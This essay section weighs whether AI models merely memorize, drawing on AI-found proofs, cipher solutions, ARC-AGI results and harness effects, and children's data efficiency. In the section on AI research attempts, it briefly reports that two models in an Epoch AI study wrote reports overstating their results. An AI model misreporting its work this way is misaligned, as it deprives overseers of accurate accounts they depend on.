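In August, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a smaller result on the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly reported at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. Within three months, it was clear that the failure had not shown a lasting limit.

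### Ciphers nobody had read

The solutions to historical ciphers can also be missing from the training data. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) reports that people using general-purpose models solved dozens of these ciphers in the fall of 2026. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that models had helped crack most of the list since mid-September. Two years earlier, Chollet had cited models' failure to shift letters by nine places as evidence that they only memorize.

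Decipherment also has a built-in check, because a wrong solution usually looks like nonsense. A model can therefore try many ideas and recognize the one that works. The simplest substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. Because English is predictable, each letter of the message gives about 3.2 bits of information about the key, so after about 28 letters only one key is likely to give readable text. Many historical ciphers are more complicated and need longer messages.

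### What remains of memorization and the blurred copy

These results refute the claim that models can only return stored answers. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a model has no unintended memorization of a proof that didn't exist when it was trained. Chollet's broader claim about templates may still be true, because a model could have learned every technique it used from published papers.

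The blurred-copy argument is harder to reconcile with these results. A model that filled in missing detail with whatever sounded plausible would write plausible proofs with gaps in them, and Lean rejects those. Chiang warned that fluent prose is no evidence of understanding, but whether a proof passes Lean doesn't depend on fluency. One could still argue that the model makes blurry guesses and Lean rejects the bad ones. If so, models should be much less reliable where nothing checks their output.

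### Two attempts at AI research

Research on AI itself gives some support to that prediction. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent one from human researchers. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method. They achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that had seen the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

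Someone who thinks models memorize would expect these poor results on an unfamiliar idea and better results on a familiar one. But the models with knowledge of the method were also newer and probably more capable, so either difference could explain their better results. A fairer test would give the same model the task with and without a description of the method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the difference between the engineering and the research is still informative, because deciding whether an experiment answers the question takes more judgment than checking whether a program runs.

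### Whether recombination is still interpolation

A critic can accept every proof and still say that the models only recombined known techniques, and one example fits this view well. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) reports a proof from a conversation with GPT-6 Astra. In the classic secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The optimal strategy hires the best candidate with probability 1/e, or about 37%. The new theorem gives the same guarantee for a problem in which the employer chooses a set of candidates under certain constraints. A day after the conversation, another team posted the same result with what Verdugo calls "an essentially identical approach".

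The model can't have copied a paper that didn't exist yet. Most likely, the ingredients were already in the literature and both teams combined them in the natural way. This also happens between human mathematicians, so it doesn't distinguish models from humans.

The Riemann proof is a harder case for the critic. If a chain of about √x theta lifts counts as a new idea, then models can contribute new ideas. If it counts as recombination, then recombination was enough to solve the best-known problem in mathematics, and calling it interpolation no longer implies much of a limit on what models can do. As with earlier claims about interpolation, the critic has to say in advance what would count as going beyond it.

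Stated that way, the position predicts that models will keep solving problems whose solutions can be built from published methods, but will fail where someone first has to invent a new concept. To test this, experts could list the open problems they think require a new concept before anyone tries them. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before some theory existed and see whether it can find the theory. Most people would probably have said that the Riemann hypothesis required a new concept, so the most famous case already counts against the prediction.

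### How much search could explain

Even if the developers generated attempts until one passed the checker, a model had to guide the search toward promising steps, because blind search would practically never succeed. Anyone who favors a deflationary reading would have to explain that guidance.

The reported amount of computation is also fairly small. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result in the October release used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, the total would be about 32 hours for each group of papers. That is enough to produce a lot of text, but only a tiny share of the possible proofs.

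The $2,000 average for the August results leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The newsletter that published Williams's article reported that OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which it solved in September. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation it used for the Hirsch disproof or how much people steered the model.

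Search is most plausible as an explanation when the answer is short and easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 is that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge found a counterexample 216 characters long, which a competent mathematician can confirm in an afternoon, according to *the tool is not the author*. Search is a less plausible explanation for the Hirsch disproof, because nobody can try out polytopes with 10^(10^19) dimensions one at a time. The model had to find a general construction and prove that it works.

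If search explains most of the record, success should rise steadily with the number of attempts, and short counterexamples should make up a large share of the results. Long proofs should be rare unless a checker can verify their parts separately. Lean can do that, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute the search explanation outright. But someone still had to decide which intermediate statements were worth proving, and a checker doesn't help with that.

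### Whether checkable domains are special

The strongest remaining deflationary argument is that mathematics is an unusually favorable subject for AI. A program can grade answers during reinforcement learning and filter out mistakes when the model is in use, and the work needs no laboratory. On this view, solving hundreds of open problems is weak evidence of what AI can do in subjects such as history, business or medicine.

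Earlier versions of the argument were narrower. When AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from the Erdős problems, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* asked what makes those problems unusual. By the end of November, models had also made major advances in number theory, geometry and optimization, so it is no longer plausible that their success depends on something peculiar to Erdős's questions.

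The broader version has better support, but the Epoch AI experiment complicates it. A training method is checkable too, because anyone can run it and measure how much the model improves, yet the two models that hadn't seen the method fell far short of it. Being checkable is evidently not enough. Training experiments differ from proofs in that they cost money and take time, and each returns a single noisy number for the whole method, while Lean can check a proof line by line. The argument therefore works better if it is about cheap, exact and frequent feedback.

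In that form, it predicts fast progress in programming and in finding software flaws, where tests are quick. It predicts slower progress in drug trials and in choosing research questions, where feedback may take years or depend on experts who disagree. Evidence against it would be models that regularly produced accepted discoveries in those slower areas, or a model trained only on checkable tasks that improved just as much at tasks that are hard to check. The generality premise requires that kind of transfer, and the mathematical results don't test for it.

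The range of subjects in which a model's results can be checked quickly can also grow. A few years ago, specialists could need months to check a long proof, which would have delayed any feedback to a model. Lean now checks such proofs in hours. Developers have a strong incentive to build similar checkers for other subjects, using simulations or automated laboratories, although a simulation is only as accurate as the theory behind it.

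## ARC-AGI: measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

An AI system that proves a famous theorem is skilled at mathematics, but the proof doesn't show how much training the skill took. Chollet thinks the amount of training matters more. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills and published a set of puzzles to measure it, now called ARC-AGI-1. Harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. AI systems have since scored above 85% on all three, and people disagree about what such scores mean.

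### Skill and what it cost to acquire

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or data will produce any level of skill at a fixed task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program can get its skill from rules that programmers wrote or from millions of practice games, and still be unable to learn anything else.

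The formula therefore divides skill by what the system needed to acquire it. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- Skill is the level the system reaches on new examples of the task.
- Priors are what it already knew about the task before it began to practice.
- Experience is the relevant information it gained during practice.
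- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples leave out.

If two systems become equally good at a task but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system counts as one-tenth as intelligent on that task. If the test only repeats the practice problems, generalization difficulty is zero, so a perfect score adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence. The full formula also weights tasks by importance and averages over different courses of practice.

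Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty by the lengths of computer programs. As with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, nobody can calculate these measures exactly. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They limit experience by giving only a few examples of each rule, and they limit priors by relying only on "core knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. Core knowledge includes expecting the world to contain solid, lasting objects, and expecting some of those objects to be agents with goals. It also includes comparing and adding small numbers, and basic geometry, such as whether one thing is inside another. The puzzles can't use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean.

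Chollet doesn't present this as the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by the word. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that the definition makes generality a matter of degree, since a more efficient learner can pick up a wider range of skills. The definition therefore sets no threshold at which a system becomes general, and we can't use it alone to determine when a system is general enough to be dangerous.

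### One puzzle worked by hand

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this small invented example, B is blue, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
First pair
B B B        B B B
B . B   ->   B Y B
B B B        B B B

Second pair
B B B . B B B        B B B . B B B
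B . B . . . B   ->   B Y B . . . B
B B B . B B B        B B B . B B B

Test
B B B B . B B
B . . B . . B   ->   ?
B B B B . B B
```

After the first pair, the rule could be to color the center of the grid or every black cell. The second pair rules out both, since the center cell and most other black cells stay black. The cell that turns yellow is inside a closed blue shape, while the shape on the right has a gap. In the test, the closed shape on the left contains two cells, so both turn yellow. The two black cells farther right in the same row have blue at either end but aren't enclosed, so they stay black.

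The rule "put yellow in the middle of any ring of eight blue cells" also fits both pairs, but it fails on the test, where the ring has ten cells. Generalization difficulty measures differences like the one between this rule and the right one.

People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take longer because they may involve several rules applied in order, or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer.

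### Scores on the grid puzzles

| Puzzles | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Test-time training, in that year's contest | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 with 172 times as much computation | 87.5% |
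| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with software from the startup Poetiq | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so small gaps between them mean little. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports the 75% score, which is for puzzles that anyone can download. The contest winners had to solve hidden puzzles on limited hardware with no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% this year.

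The first contest winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and did no learning. The 2024 contest result came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the few examples in each puzzle before the model answers.

Before reasoning models arrived, four years of larger language models and falling loss raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 only from 0% to 5%. o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored at least 70 percentage points higher, after reinforcement learning and with far more computation per puzzle. This supports Chollet's claim that a model which only predicts the next token can't handle new puzzles well, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models of this kind still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But this limitation did little to prevent rapid progress, since the best score rose from 5% to 87.5% in seven months.

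Small systems can also earn a middling score. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on little more than the puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. They solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short programs, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Neither system can do most of what a chatbot does. The same score can therefore mean different things, depending on what a system's designers built in and how much data the system learned from.

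### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The game waits for every move, so quick reactions don't help.

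Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. When people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize ends the attempt at about that point to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15, or 10%.

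Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write thousands of tokens before each move without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the player needs, not how much computation it uses. Experience is one of the two quantities in the denominator of Chollet's formula.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published on March 25, reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them solved it completely, so the human score doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game. The human action counts come only from players who finished the level.

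The best model listed in the technical paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models to find out why models did so badly. One common problem was that a model correctly identified what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

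### What the two harnesses keep

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on September 3, reported results for the new model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and context.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its visible reply. Its hidden reasoning disappears after each move, as if a player kept losing their memory and had only a notepad to rely on. With the Provider Adapter, the hidden reasoning stays available from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit. Astra's scores and the cost of each run were:

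| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did far better with the Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. For this model, keeping what it had worked out mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The Adapter was also cheaper, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same rules repeatedly.

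Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still an eightfold increase in two months. The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% reflects both a better model and better memory, and their effects can't be separated without a result for Sol on the Adapter.

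Other experiments show how much a harness can raise scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both older than Astra, scored 99% this way without any change to their parameters. However, they played the public games, which are easier, and got a second attempt at games that went badly.

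A harness can also contain much of the solution. In the technical paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University built. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize took this as a reason to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, since it wanted to measure the model and not the people who prepared it for the games.

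That objection is weaker against the Adapter, which contains no strategies for these games and uses features available to any developer. The people in the human tests also kept their memories between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Adapter result is closer to what people can do with Astra in practice. This makes the Adapter result more relevant to forecasting dangerous abilities, because anyone misusing a model will choose the best harness available.

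Faisal gives the latest scores, from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's lead with the Standard harness suggests that models are also getting better at deciding what to write down.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need to explore more. It now says that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as a person.

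The comparison favors the model in one respect, because Astra could reason at length before each move without lowering its score, while people had a 90-minute session for about nine games. People also had little reason to limit their actions, because they earned $5 for each game they solved regardless of how many actions they took. These differences could explain part of Astra's lead, but they are unlikely to explain how it finished nearly every level of games it had to figure out for itself.

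Astra was much more expensive than a person. The test set has 55 games, so the maximum-effort run with the Adapter cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. But on earlier versions of ARC-AGI, costs fell quickly, which weakened this objection. In December 2024, the larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 did about as well for $12 a puzzle, largely because it made far fewer attempts in parallel.

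### Astra's notes and Marcus's reading

While playing, Astra wrote compact notes in its own notation. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed the exact order in which to extend and retract parts of a mechanism. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

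Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds them, but says nobody knows how robust the ability is, which he considers the key question. He doesn't regard the score as proof of general intelligence. He expects Astra to do best where its answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

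How far this vindicates Marcus depends on how Astra came to write such notes, and he acknowledges that little is known about how the system works. If OpenAI built in special symbolic machinery, he was right about both the goal and the method. If a neural network learned to handle symbols through ordinary training, he was right that symbolic models are useful but had less reason to doubt that networks could acquire them.

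The notes and programs count against the memorization reading, even in Chollet's broad sense. Astra's maze programs look very much like new programs built on the spot, which Chollet said in 2024 that language models hardly ever produce. Searching a maze is a standard technique, but Astra had to discover this game's rules by playing and then fit the technique to them. A critic could call that a template for learning games, but a critic who counts such a general template as memorization gives up most of the original objection.

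### Training on lookalikes

Developers may have achieved these scores by training on large amounts of data, which Chollet designed the test to prevent. ARC Prize believes this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. A developer can use a model to generate and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would produce such a wide range of puzzles that any hidden test puzzle would be similar to one in the training data.

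ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", even though the puzzles reach a model as grids of digits with no mention of ARC or colors. This is direct evidence of training on ARC material, and the model must have seen plenty of it. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that material, since a person who had practiced on old puzzles would also know the code.

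The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make targeted training harder by making the hidden games different from the 25 public ones and from one another. They judged two games too similar if a single program could play both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This test applies the compression idea from earlier as a measure of novelty. It can't guard against a developer who privately commissions thousands of new games, because the designers have no access to those games.

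Nothing public shows whether OpenAI did that for Astra. Its results on other tests are mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on a broad index of ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Its results improved on long pieces of office work but fell by about as much on a test weighted toward economically valuable tasks. A large gain in general learning ability should probably have helped on more of these tests. Targeted training would explain the pattern, but so would an ability that mainly helps with exploring an unfamiliar environment, which most of those tests don't require. Astra also decoded a historical letter that nobody had read, which practice at video games is unlikely to explain.

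There is less doubt about the contest entries, because their designers say what they did. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card. Each agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had ruled out, and nobody trained the model on the test games. But one person designed the system for ARC, and Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design and training. Some of the skill therefore came from the designer, as it does in a chess program.

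### New versions and moved goalposts

OpenAI announced Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether AI can create new ideas and is due in early 2027.

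To a skeptic of the tests, this looks like moving the goalposts. Chollet answered a similar complaint in 2019, arguing that people who stop being impressed by chess programs aren't changing their standard, because skill at chess was never evidence of intelligence in a machine. That answer is less convincing for ARC, which was supposed to be a test that skill alone couldn't pass. A better answer is that ARC Prize announced in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove general intelligence. It defines the goal as learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and describes each version of the test as a measure of the remaining gap.

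This position can still be refuted, but only when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted nine months before a system reached 75% on its public puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before Astra. The time people need has also risen, from 30 seconds for a puzzle to about eight minutes for a game.

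### Whether the test still works after it is passed

The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that failing the test rules out general intelligence but passing doesn't establish it. The claim about passing follows from Chollet's definition. The claim about failing now needs a qualification, because a model can score zero on a game with one harness and 97% on the same game with another. A failure may only show that the model had no good way to remember what it learned.

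Passing is harder to interpret than failing because the formula divides skill by prior knowledge and experience. While models scored near zero, their prior knowledge hardly mattered, since zero divided by anything is zero. Now that skill is close to the maximum, the result depends on the denominator, which the test measures only in part. It counts a model's actions in the game but not the trillions of tokens of text, or the unknown number of practice games, that the model trained on beforehand. Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and by that rule no language model's score has measured its intelligence.

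A high score therefore no longer shows whether a model learns efficiently or was thoroughly prepared with similar games. New games could show this if designers made them after the model's training had ended and broke assumptions that all earlier games shared. For example, objects might pass through one another, or the effect of a key might depend on what the player did ten moves before. A model that had mainly practiced on games resembling the earlier ones should do much worse on these new games, while people should slow down only a little.

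However, the generality premise doesn't require efficiency in Chollet's full sense. Developers pretrain a model once, and it can then attempt any number of unfamiliar tasks. If it learns each task in a few attempts, the inefficiency of its pretraining hardly matters to the people its actions affect. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that leading models can now learn this quickly in small worlds with fixed rules, where they can experiment and see the results immediately. It provides much less evidence about settings where the rules change or mistakes can't be undone.

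## Sample efficiency: why people need far less data

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar video games in fewer actions than people needed, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some researchers think this need for data shows that language models lack something basic to human learning, and that general AI can't be built until someone finds it. The argument is about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data.

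### Ten million words and ten trillion

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or under 100 million by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear 10^7 to 10^8 words in early development, and that large models train on 10^12 to 10^13. The models therefore train on between 10,000 (10^12 / 10^8) and a million (10^13 / 10^7) times as many words as a child hears.

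These totals aren't directly comparable, because a large model knows a good deal about organic chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages, and a 13-year-old doesn't. It would be fairer to ask how much text a model needs to match a child at something both can do, and the answer depends heavily on the task.

The ratio also counts only words, but children see and touch the things people talk about. Adding pictures has not helped small models much so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baseline models. Perhaps nobody has found a good way to use the pictures yet, but children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't fully explain why children need so few words.

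Conversation may matter more. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model write stories and used reinforcement learning to reward it according to a larger model's ratings. A model trained on 90 million words, and then in this way with only 1 million words of input, got better ratings than one trained on 500 million words. However, it wrote 331,200 stories during this training, and the same larger model provided both the rewards and the ratings used to measure progress. That larger model had been trained on trillions of tokens.

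Finally, a model can read the same text many times. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest in training models on a child-sized amount of text, at first set no limit on this. Since 2025 it has capped the total words a model reads, counting repeats, at ten times the size of the allowed corpus, so a model with a 100-million-word corpus may still read a billion words.

### Children speed up

Part of the gap may come from how children's learning changes with age. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had marked on a checklist which words their child said, on at least three occasions. Frank fitted a model in which the probability P that a child says a given word depends on age t:

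$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = c + \kappa \log t$$

Here c depends on the child and on how hard the word is. Every month of listening contributes equally if κ is 1, and later months contribute more if κ is higher. Across the five sets of records, estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

For example, a child with a 10% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months would have about a 13% chance at 24 months if κ were 1, and about a 78% chance if κ were 12.

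For comparison, Frank trained 180 small GPT-2-style models on between half a million and 24 million words of speech to and by children. A child hears roughly 24 million words by age three. An equivalent measure of how quickly the models learned each word clustered around 1. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining reducible loss, however much data a model had already seen. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. The two versions of the Chinchilla law, fitted to models trained on up to 10,000 times as much text, have similar exponents of 0.28 and 0.37.

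Frank rightly calls the acceleration a "candidate explanation" for the data gap. The formula uses age, not a count of words heard, so κ includes anything that improves as a child grows, such as memory, processing speed and the ability to pronounce words. Frank also suggests that children learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. If maturation explains most of the effect, developers have little to copy. A model might also learn how to learn, but probably not from 24 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite evidence that the mechanism models use to learn within a prompt appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

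### Models trained on one child's home

Two other studies from 2026 used recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families and tested them with pairs of sentences, where guessing gives 50%. One type of model scored 55% on grammar when it learned from a single family (142,000 tokens on average) and 67% when it learned from all 20 (2.8 million tokens). Its score on basic world knowledge was 50% in both cases. Models trained on simple dialogues written by GPT-4 improved more on meaning and world knowledge as the data grew. One possible reason is that people at home rarely describe what everyone can see, so a transcript of "put that over there" doesn't show what "that" is or where "there" is.

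In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 16 models, each on 100,000 words from a different child's home. The models predicted speech from their own child's home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from a model's training sample, such as names and household terms. A much simpler program that only counts sequences of up to five words found almost the same pattern of similarity between homes (a correlation of 0.91).

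With so little data, models mostly learn which words people use in a particular home. This fits the memorization reading well. But some children hear 100,000 words in a few days, so the result can't show what a model would learn from a whole childhood of speech.

### What the BabyLM challenge has achieved

The BabyLM contest limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears over a whole childhood. In the first contest, in 2023, the winning design outperformed Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the organizers' tests. By 2025 some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A model can therefore do well on grammar with roughly the amount of language a child hears, so the ratio of 10,000 or more is misleading for grammar.

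Other abilities lag well behind. The 2025 entries fell short of both Llama and people on tests of language understanding, and Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little data could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. The popular idea of training on easy text before harder text has mostly failed. In a snapshot of the 2026 leaderboard for the 10-million-word limit, ten leading entries scored between 36 and 41 on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5.

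*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous AI research system that produced the model with the best overall score on that leaderboard. The model only narrowly beat the best outside entry, 42.25 to 41.80, but AI is now doing some of the research into how AI could learn from less data.

### Sutskever's and Patel's argument

In 2025, two people made the fullest case that general AI is further off because models need so much more data than people do, though neither thinks it is impossible or even very far away. Sutskever, who by then ran the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as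 well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

Patel made a version of this argument about work in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he described trying to get models to help edit his show. The models were passable from the start but, unlike his human editors, did not improve over the months. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, which would not teach anyone to play, however good the instructions became.

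Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. People learn new skills from far less data than models.
2. The difference lies in how people learn, not just in what they are born knowing.
3. Most jobs depend on details that no training set contains, so a worker has to learn them on the job.
4. Developers can't make up for slow learning with more data, because the supply is limited and nobody can prepare a model for every workplace.
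5. General AI therefore has to wait for a better way of learning.

In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in companies paying to train them on web browsers and Excel in advance, and if they won't, general AI isn't imminent. He estimated that learning on the job at a human level might take another five to ten years.

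### Childhood or evolution

One objection to the second step is that evolution also gave people a long pretraining. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good, and our ancestors needed good vision for hundreds of millions of years. But people also quickly learn algebra and programming, which our ancestors didn't need, so he infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period."

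This inference is weaker than it sounds, because algebra and programming, though new, may draw on older abilities such as planning, language and a sense of quantity. Quick learning in a new subject could therefore come from broad inherited knowledge as well as from a better learning method.

The size of the genome, however, supports Sutskever's view. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes at most, and only part of that concerns the brain. That is far too little to hold the contents of a large training corpus. Evolution drew on an enormous amount of experience, but what we inherit from it has to be compact, such as a way of learning and a few useful expectations.

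Pretraining is therefore partly like evolution and partly like childhood learning, as Sutskever says himself, and neither comparison is exact. If it is mainly like evolution, a child's 100 million words should be compared with the data a model learns from after pretraining, and we can infer little about that comparison from the ratio of 10,000 or more.

### Learning within a prompt

After pretraining, models can learn quickly from the prompt. GPT-4 needed only 16 worked examples to add fairly well in base 9, and Gemini 1.5 learned to translate a rare language from two reference books. If pretraining data isn't counted, models sometimes need no more data than people do.

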